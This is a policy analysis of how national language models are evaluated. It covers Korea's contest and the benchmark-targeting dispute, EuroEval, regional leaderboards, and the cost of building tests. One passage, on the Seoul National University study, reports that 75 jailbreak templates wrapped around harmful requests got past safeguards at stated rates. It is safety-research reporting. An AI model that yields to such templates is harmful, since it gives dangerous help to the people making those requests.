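Before the result, some in the industry already suspected that entrants might use benchmark-targeted training, which Koreans call "benchmaxing".

The suspicion centred on AfterQuery, an American company that looks for a model's weak areas and sells data and training methods to improve them. 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* cites people in the industry as saying that AfterQuery approached entrants around the time of a machine-learning conference in Korea in July. It reportedly suggested that its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks.

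AfterQuery later announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*. AfterQuery promoted the model's results on four tests. Two of them, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, were in the index in August, and a third had been in an earlier version.

Lim denied that Motif had bought the data to raise its score. He said that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent tasks, that any generally useful model needs such data, and that scores rise because the model gets better at those tasks. His explanation is plausible, because a developer that wants its model to handle bank customers' requests has to train it on something similar, and that training ought to raise the model's score on a benchmark of such requests.

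The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company said it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, which means training a model so closely to a test that its ability doesn't carry over to other tasks. The ministry also consulted its experts, concluded that the competition had been fair and left the scores unchanged. Nobody has established any misconduct by Motif.

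An industry source told 서 that Artificial Analysis receives only a model's answers and can't tell from them what data the developer trained it on. The objection is sound, because contamination tests work poorly on reasoning models even with better access. But it isn't evidence against Motif, since it applies equally to the other three entrants.

Even a perfect test for memorisation would not show whether a higher benchmark score reflects a similar improvement at other work. If a data company wrote 5,000 new banking tasks in the style of τ³-Banking, a model trained on them would have no test questions to memorise, but it might improve much more on that test than at other office work.

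Some competitors have asked Motif to publish its scores from before and after it used AfterQuery's data. The scores would be more informative if they included tests that nobody had prepared for:

targeting effect = gain on the index's agent tests − gain on other agent tests

If the data raised scores on both the index tests and the others by 8 points, it improved the model generally. If it raised scores by 8 points on the index tests but 1 point on the others, most of the gain was specific to the index tests. Motif doesn't appear to have published either set of figures.

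The two tests that AfterQuery promoted probably can't explain all of Motif's lead. If each test counted for half of its category, τ³-Banking would count for 17% of the index and Terminal-Bench for 12%. Motif would have had to beat Upstage by an average of about 34 points on the two tests to gain 10 points on the index from them alone. That would be a very large gap, though AfterQuery's data may also have helped on other tests.

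A score inflated by such training could not have caused another team's elimination, because Motif was eliminated anyway. The incentive to train this way will be stronger in the next round. One contest point was worth 4 index points, and LG finished third, only 0.9 contest points behind Upstage, so an extra 4 index points would have put LG ahead.

Artificial Analysis tries to limit such preparation by changing its tests. Version 5.0 of the index replaced most of the August tests, including τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and this change probably also explains the fall in K2 Horizon's score. Five of the nine tests in version 5.0, with 60% of the weight, are private. If the company runs the four August models on this version and Motif keeps a similar lead, the suspicion of targeted training will look much weaker.

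### Three releases of the scores

The ministry released the results in stages. On 18 August, it gave only the average score and the gap between first and last place for each of the three categories, according to *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026). The gaps were 4.0 points for benchmarks, 2.4 for experts and 5.0 for users. Ryu described them as very slight, but the gap in users' scores was larger than the 4.8-point gap between first and last place overall.

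Two days later the ministry named the leading team on each of the five items. An official said it had withheld the names because naming the leaders in the first round had drawn complaints about stigmatising the other teams (김, 2026, *독자 AI 프로젝트 평가 투명성 논란에 과기정통부 항목별 1위 공개*). The full scores came out on 27 August, after Motif publicly asked for them and the other teams agreed.

The worry about stigma was reasonable, because potential customers could see from the last release that Motif had come last with experts, start-up heads and the public. But outsiders need the full scores to see that the users' votes decided the elimination, or that another conversion formula would have eliminated LG. The full scores also support some of the ministry's statements, such as that the public's ratings alone had not changed the result. It is fair to publish the scores of a company that enters a contest for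 public money, and the ministry could have made this a condition of entry.

The release gives the experts' score as a single figure, with no reasons and no breakdown into strategy, results and impact. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) quotes an employee of one competing company who welcomed the scores but complained that nobody could tell how the ministry had chosen the experts or what they had based their marks on. An employee of another company argued against naming the experts because, once named, they could not serve again, and Korea has few qualified people. The ministry could avoid this problem by publishing each expert's marks and comments without names.

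### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted its elimination, then filed a formal objection on 25 August. It asked for each team's detailed scores, the basis of the benchmark points, the experts' criteria and the method behind the users' ratings, including whether the users knew whose models they were rating. It said it was not seeking reinstatement and would not take part in the third round. 유 suggests that the company was concerned about its future business, since a government verdict of poor usability could put off customers.

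Motif's competitors told 장 and colleagues that the four teams had settled the criteria together over several meetings, so Motif must have known them. They also accused Motif of moving on to the choice of experts as soon as the ministry had published the scores, while saying too little about AfterQuery. Both criticisms have some merit, but a company can know the criteria in advance without knowing how the experts applied them.

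The ministry gave itself 15 days to decide, and an official said it would look mainly for faults of procedure and form. It could therefore have found a miscounted vote or an undisclosed conflict of interest, but was unlikely to consider whether 25 points was the right weight for the index. This limit is sensible if the entrants agreed to the weights beforehand, because without it every loser could ask for different ones.

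On 10 September the ministry's agency told Motif that it had rejected the objection. *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (김, 2026) reports that the notice apparently gave no reasons and did not address the points Motif had raised. The ministry promised to explain its decision to Motif separately. No public explanation appears to have followed by early December.

The full scores came out two days after Motif filed its objection, so the objection did have some effect. But the appeal ended without published reasons, so the remaining teams can't tell which complaints the ministry considered or why it dismissed them. They will compete under the same ministry in the next round and could face the same problems.

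### The third round

The ministry plans to choose two finalists from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in early 2027. It does not appear to have announced the rules by early December 2026. In August it said it would review the first two rounds, consult the three teams and settle the method as soon as possible.

The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still suits a field that changes every few months. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, reports that the ministry intends to use a "moving target", working out development goals and evaluation methods with the entrants as the technology changes.

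Changing the tests makes it harder to train for them, but changing the criteria late can look like favouritism. The organiser can guard against both problems by fixing the weights, the conversion formula and the kinds of ability tested at the start, and keeping the questions secret until the teams have submitted their models. Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, said that if the ministry means to give usability a large role again, it should set specific targets in advance so that companies can prepare and accept the result.

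Usability is difficult to define. The National Assembly's research service wants the evaluation to cover the models' market share, their contribution to Korean industry, and how many people and companies use them. But Ahn Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, said Korea lacks objective data on the use of domestic models, so the ministry would have to rely on subjective judgements. The columnist who defended the second round suggests measuring response times, running costs and the share of real tasks that a model completes. Whether users will see the models' names is also undecided.

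Employees of the remaining teams have told reporters that the 40 points for benchmarks are open to negotiation. One wants benchmarks to count for less, because a developer can raise even a fairly small model's score by concentrating on particular tests. An employee of another company warned that giving benchmarks less weight would give more power to the experts, whose marking nobody outside can check.

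This change would favor some teams over others. If benchmarks had counted for 20 points in August, and expert and user scores had split the other 80 in their existing proportions, SK Telecom would still have come first with 75.6 points, but LG would have overtaken Upstage for second place, by 74.8 to 74.3.

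## What independent evaluation would require

South Korea's ministry could pay for an outside testing company, ten experts and 234 users to judge four models. Few language communities can afford that, but an outside check still needs eight things. Earlier cases show what goes wrong when one is missing.

| Requirement | What fails without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paid speakers who write and review questions | Bad questions go unnoticed | A sample of 250 items from Iceland's HellaSwag contained no valid ones |
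| A custodian who builds no competing model | One developer's staff can read questions that rivals can't | Institutes behind two Arabic models contributed to BALSAM |
| Computing power | Evaluators cut answers short or test fewer models | Hungarian researchers could not afford a limit that let Racka finish reasoning |
| Weights or a stable interface | Outsiders can't test the model at all | OTP offers neither |
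| Shared testing software | Different teams' scores aren't comparable | Four packages word the GPQA prompt in four ways |
| Published answers to each question | Readers can't tell a wrong answer from a marking fault | GPT-4.1 scored 25.3% on Persian school mathematics |
| A right of reply | Disputes over settings and criteria stay unresolved | Motif lost its appeal without published reasons |
| Money for renewal | Questions leak or become too easy | AraGen fell far behind its plan for new questions |

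Publishing every answer conflicts with keeping questions hidden. If a developer's server receives 1,000 hidden yes/no questions and the custodian then publishes which ones the model got right, the developer can work out the whole answer key from one submission. The custodian should therefore hold back the results for each question until it retires the set.

An evaluator can easily give the developer a right of reply by sending it the evaluation settings and a count of blank or unfinished answers two weeks before publication, then printing any objection beside the results. The developer could use that time to point out problems such as a token limit that was too low, but could not block publication.

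### EuroEval

EuroEval is the closest thing to a shared testing service for Europe's smaller languages. Dan Saattrup Nielsen, who now publishes as Dan Saattrup Smart, started it as ScandEval, which covered Icelandic, Faroese and the Scandinavian languages. *Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) added German, Dutch and English, and more languages followed. Version 17.2.0 of the software was released in April 2026 (EuroEval, 2026).

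The 2024 paper describes how the software turns results into a ranking:

1. It runs each model ten times on each dataset. Every run uses different worked examples in the prompt and a different random sample of the test questions, drawn with replacement (a bootstrap).
2. It averages the ten scores and gives the best model a rank score of 1.
3. It checks whether the next model is significantly worse. If so, it divides the gap by the standard deviation of all the models' scores and adds the result to the rank score. If the best model scores 80, the next 74 and the standard deviation is 12, the second model gets 1 + 6/12 = 1.5.
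4. It averages each model's rank scores over all the datasets. Lower is better.

Few leaderboards make any allowance for chance, so this is an advance. But the significance test seems too lenient. It uses Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

where m is a model's average score and s the standard deviation of its ten runs. For a model that gets 70% of 2,048 questions right, resampling alone makes s about 1 point, so a lead of 0.8 points counts as significant. The ten runs all draw on the same 2,048 questions, however, so averaging them can't show how the models would do on new ones. Two models that disagree on 10% of the questions would need a lead of a little over 1 point, and models tested on separate samples would need 2.4.

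EuroEval also has ties to organisations that build models. The EU's TrustLLM project has funded it. The same project trained a 7.8-billion-parameter model for Germanic languages, according to CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*. Nielsen's employer, the Alexandra Institute, is one of four Danish institutions sharing 30.7 million kroner (roughly $4.5 million) of state money to develop and evaluate Danish models, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million*. On its software page, EuroEval thanks Google and OpenAI for free credits, and Miðeind for paying to test GPT-4 Turbo in Icelandic and Faroese.

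EuroEval therefore has a stake in at least one model. This would matter far more if it held hidden questions, but its questions and code are public, so anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test.

EuroEval's dependence on one person, Nielsen, may be the bigger risk. A 2025 copy of its code repository shows that he had submitted 96 of the 129 proposed code changes and opened many of the 156 requests to evaluate particular models.

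Without paid writers, EuroEval has also relied on shortcuts. A volunteer added European Portuguese with three datasets from Portuguese sources and four machine-translated ones. For its summarising test, *A Benchmark for language models on European Portuguese* used the first two sentences of each newspaper article as the correct summary. A model that summarises the whole article well could lose marks for not repeating the opening. People checked the quality of questions in 30 of the more than 300 languages in *MultiWikiQA* (2025), the machine-written reading test that did badly in Iceland.

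The shared software is easier to defend. The release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms describe dozens of repairs that a small team working alone might never have made. One version of an outside program garbled some models' output and lowered their scores, so EuroEval blocked it. In 2025 EuroEval raised its reasoning limit from 8,192 tokens to 32,768 because several models ran out of tokens and returned blank answers. The Hungarian researchers had the same problem with Racka in 2026, using the 8,192-token limit.

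Developers can also use an independent evaluation service, but they may still misinterpret the results. For example, the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) includes the Polish model's EuroEval ranking and suggests that the model does relatively well in German because German and Polish are similar. That explanation is doubtful, since German is a Germanic language and Polish is Slavic.

### Armenia and Estonia

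A small group can test a wide range of models in one language. Metric AI Lab, a non-commercial Armenian group, tested most of the leading commercial models and several open ones for *ArmBench-LLM 1.0* (2026). The tasks include university exams, grammar correction, translation and restoring missing spaces in scanned text.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.635, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with 0.617, and cost about a fiftieth as much to test. It also beat Gemini 3 Pro, which ranks higher on international leaderboards. A buyer in Armenia who relied on those leaderboards might have paid more for a model that was worse in Armenian. The announcement gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

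Metric AI Lab left out Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 because the models behaved too inconsistently during testing. It had similar trouble with xAI's Grok 4.20 through the API, but not on Grok's website. Independent evaluators who rely on a company's API may therefore be unable to measure what ordinary users get. The group also used one simple prompt for every model, which it says probably lowered the scores of small models.

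The lab also builds models, but the ones it mentions convert text into numbers for search and don't compete in this ranking. The ranking's questions are public, so developers can train on them.

In Estonia, a public body, the Institute of the Estonian Language, runs *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, which ranks models on six tests, including ones on idioms, terminology and resistance to propaganda. The institute publishes the data behind the ranking. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on whichever tests it was given. If models typically score 90 on one test and 50 on another, a model tested only on the first will look 20 points better than an equally good model tested on both. The institute publishes how many tests each model was given, so readers can leave out incomplete results.

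The institute also collects text for language technology, including Estonian language models. Aedmaa and Uiboaed (2025), in *Advancing Language Resources*, report that the institute had gathered 8 billion words towards a target of 15 billion. A body in this position could search its collection for test questions before releasing the text. But if the same staff choose the training text and write the tests, they may draw on the same sources for both.

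### African languages: AfroBench and Masakhane

African researchers have built tests through Masakhane, a grassroots community working on language technology for African languages, rather than through a single institution. MasakhaNER, its 2021 test of how well models find names in text, has 61 authors. Ten of them later co-wrote IrokoBench, a wider test for African languages.

Uppadhyay and colleagues found that Sub-Saharan Africa has the largest share of datasets written in the language itself, which they attribute to MasakhaNER, IrokoBench and AfroBench. Crediting IrokoBench seems generous, because one of its parts, AfriMGSM, consists of mathematics problems translated from English. Still, the three suites show that researchers can cover many languages without a national model or a single national funder. Africa-focused tests account for nearly all the coverage of the Atlantic-Congo family,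 with 39 languages.

Across all regions, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that tests typically cover one to three kinds of task in a language with few resources, compared with 14 in the best-served languages. There are almost no safety tests for small languages.

Developers also rarely use these tests. Of the 23 model releases in the review, 35% reported no multilingual test, and almost none used AfroBench or IrokoBench. Publishing a good test evidently isn't enough to make developers report a score on it, but a community with access to the models can run its own tests.

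Public questions can also leak into training data. In one check, models had to pick the original wording of a question from five options, four of them altered, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On AfriMGSM, they succeeded 45.7% of the time in English and 15.3% in the other languages. The models may have memorized the English problems but not the African translations. Weak rewording in small languages could also explain the low figure, as with Uppadhyay and colleagues' paraphrase check.

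### Ten models from six countries

A university team can check national models without the developers' help. For a paper at EMNLP 2025, a leading language technology conference, Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University tested ten models from the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden. They ran multiple-choice questions five times per model in each of six languages. Fifteen native speakers then rated written answers about local customs, as well as continuations of well-known novels, without knowing which model had written them.

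The table compares each national model with GPT-4o in the language closest to its home market. The speakers rated the answers about customs for fluency and cultural fit on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Language | Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o's accuracy (%) | Fluency | GPT-4o's fluency | Cultural fit | GPT-4o's cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | French | 95.2 | 98.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
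| Qwen2-72B | Chinese | 85.3 | 81.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| HyperClovaX | Korean | 71.7 | 87.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Exaone3-7.8B | Korean | 44.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | Thai | 45.8 | 72.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | Norwegian | 61.4 | 95.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Chae and colleagues concluded that national models don't always serve their users as well as people claim. The three largest national models in the table were rated slightly above GPT-4o for fluency but below it for cultural fit, the quality that is supposed to justify building them.

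The comparison with Llama 3 8B, which both Typhoon and the Nordic model are built on, is fairer to the small models. Typhoon got about three fewer of the 227 Thai questions right than Llama, and the Nordic model got one fewer of the 101 Norwegian questions right, gaps too small to mean anything. Speakers, however, rated Typhoon's Thai fluency 3.0 and Llama's 1.0, the lowest possible score. The Nordic model did worse than Llama on both fluency and cultural fit.

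The Nordic result needs particular care because a Swedish institute built the model and the study did not test it in Swedish. The ratings also come from very few people. For the novels, nearly all the Thai, Norwegian and Chinese scores are whole or half points, and nearly all the others are thirds. That would fit two raters for each of the first three languages and three for each of the rest, or 15 in total.

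Chae and colleagues also tested safety, which developers of national models often leave out and which tests of language and culture don't cover. They put ten harmful requests into 75 templates designed to get around a model's safeguards. The attempts succeeded 15.6% of the time against Llama 3 8B, and roughly two to three times as often against Typhoon and the Nordic model.

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The design is still useful because it combines exam questions, blind ratings and a safety check, and most communities could afford a version of it in one language.

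### A budget for one language

Suppose a community wants a test of 1,500 reviewed questions. If a model scored 70%, the margin of error would be 2.3 points either way. If two models disagreed on 10% of the questions, the test could reliably detect a gap of 2.3 points between them.

Only 17 of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed disclose pay, so sourced pay rates are hard to find. Pariksha paid its Indian raters the equivalent of 120 rupees an hour, or about $1.50. The budget uses that rate as a floor and assumes $30 an hour, including taxes and training, for a richer country.

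Metric AI Lab reported that testing four models on ArmBench cost $2.71, $3.28, $16.49 and $160.20, an average of $45.67. The computing budget assumes that the new test would cost the same per run.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost at the Indian rate | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,800 drafts, 30 minutes each, one in six rejected | $1,350 | $27,000 |
| Review | Two speakers per draft, 10 minutes each | $900 | $18,000 |
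| Settling disagreements | 300 drafts, 20 minutes each | $150 | $3,000 |
| Coordinator and custodian | 800 hours at $6 or $50 | $4,800 | $40,000 |
| Running the models | 20 models, three runs each at $45.67 | $2,740 | $2,740 |
| Secure server and software | Flat sum | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total for the first year | | $14,940 | $95,740 |

In the richer country, paying people accounts for 92% of the cost and running the models for 3%. Writing time is the least certain assumption. If each draft took an hour, the total would rise by $27,000. Questions on law or medicine would cost more, because lawyers and doctors charge more than $30 an hour. The Indian total is probably also too low, since Pariksha's rate was for judging answers, and writing good questions takes more skill.

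Replacing every question each year would cost about $479,000 over five years at the higher rate. Replacing a third each year would cost about $351,000, and the questions that carry over would let the custodian compare one year's scores with the next. But some questions would stay in use for three years and have longer to leak.

### Languages with few trained annotators

Some communities could not find enough people to write 1,800 drafts, however much they paid. For these communities, a small test written by experts is better than a large one that nobody has read. Ingimundarson and colleagues cite research showing that small, carefully written tests are often at least as good as larger synthetic ones.

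Evaluators with only a small test have to ask a simpler question. For instance, a health service could write 100 tasks that a model must handle before nurses use it. If the tasks are a fair sample of the work and the model passes all 100, its true failure rate is probably below 3%. That result doesn't rank the model against others, but it may be enough for the health service to decide whether nurses can use it.

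A small test can also check whether a national model beats its base model. Suppose both answer the same 150 questions and disagree on 30. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about 15 of those. The national model would have to be right on at least 21 of the 30, an 8-point lead on the whole test, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Smaller gains would go undetected, so the evaluator should report them as "no clear difference" rather than a tie.

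Communities can also share the work that doesn't require a speaker of the language. If five communities shared a full-time coordinator at $80,000 and one server at $5,000, each would pay $17,000 for these instead of $45,000, and the yearly cost per language would fall from about $96,000 to $68,000. Each community would still need its own writers and reviewers.

The European Commission's translation service already works across languages in this way. Slator reports that the service's version of MMLU has more than 1,000 questions and lists 16 official EU languages. The service has also published quality criteria for others who write such tests. Shared questions make languages easier to compare, but they can't replace local ones on law, history or customs.

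The test can be oral for a language that people speak but seldom write. Speakers record questions, the model replies aloud, and other speakers judge whether the reply is correct and natural. People who can't read or type the language can then take part. The evaluator should also give the model transcripts of some recordings, to separate failures of speech recognition from failures of knowledge. In a very small community, listeners may recognise the voices, so speakers need a say in who can hear the recordings.

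### Tests or models first?

The first argument for governments to fund tests before national models is that tests cost less. The Danish grant of roughly $4.5 million would pay for 47 years of the test at $95,740 a year. The test is also useful whichever model people choose, and it can show whether a country needs its own model.

Suppose a government plans to spend $4.5 million on a model, and there is a probability q that a test would show an existing model to be good enough. Testing first saves money on average if

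q × $4,500,000 > $95,740

which means that q has to be only a little over 2%. Given how often foreign models outscored national ones in the Seoul study, the real figure is probably much higher. The calculation assumes, however, that the government would act on a disappointing result and that it wants the model only for its performance. A government may also want a model that it can run on its own computers or that no foreign company can withdraw.

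Supporters also hope that a good test will push foreign companies to improve their models in the language. The neglect of AfroBench suggests that a test rarely has this effect by itself. Companies would have a stronger reason to improve their models if a ministry or hospital refused to buy any model without a published score on the test.

One objection is that building models trains people. When the Alexandra Institute joined TrustLLM, its project manager told GTS, the network of Danish technology institutes, that the work would "further build our competencies". This benefit is real, and writing tests doesn't teach anyone to run a large training job. But writing tests does teach other skills, as shown by the ten researchers who worked on MasakhaNER and then on IrokoBench. Training a model also needn't be expensive. The computing for Hungary's Racka would have cost about €20,500 at commercial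 rates, less than a quarter of the test budget at $30 an hour. Cost is therefore a strong argument against large national models but a weak one against small adaptations that researchers use to learn.

Another objection is that developers will train their models to score well on public tests. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Generative Era* (Nielsen, 2024) lists this among the drawbacks of benchmarks. Some of this training is welcome to a government that wants better models, because a company that trains on Thai medical questions may produce a model that is better at Thai medicine, but the score no longer reliably measures the improvement. Publishing a practice set and testing on hidden questions keeps most of the incentive to improve and protects the measurement, though it again requires a trusted custodian.

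The hardest objection is that a ministry that has paid for a model has a reason to want it to score well, and may also control the test's budget. This arrangement is already common. The Danish grant covers both models and evaluation, and the European Union is putting more than €20 million into the OpenEuroLLM family of models while its own translation service writes a benchmark.

A government can reduce the conflict of interest by having a body outside the ministry that funds the model run the test, with a budget fixed for several years so that nobody can cut it after a bad result. Neighbouring countries could go further and hold each other's hidden test questions. An Estonian institute has little reason to favour a Latvian model, and Latvian speakers could still write and review every question.
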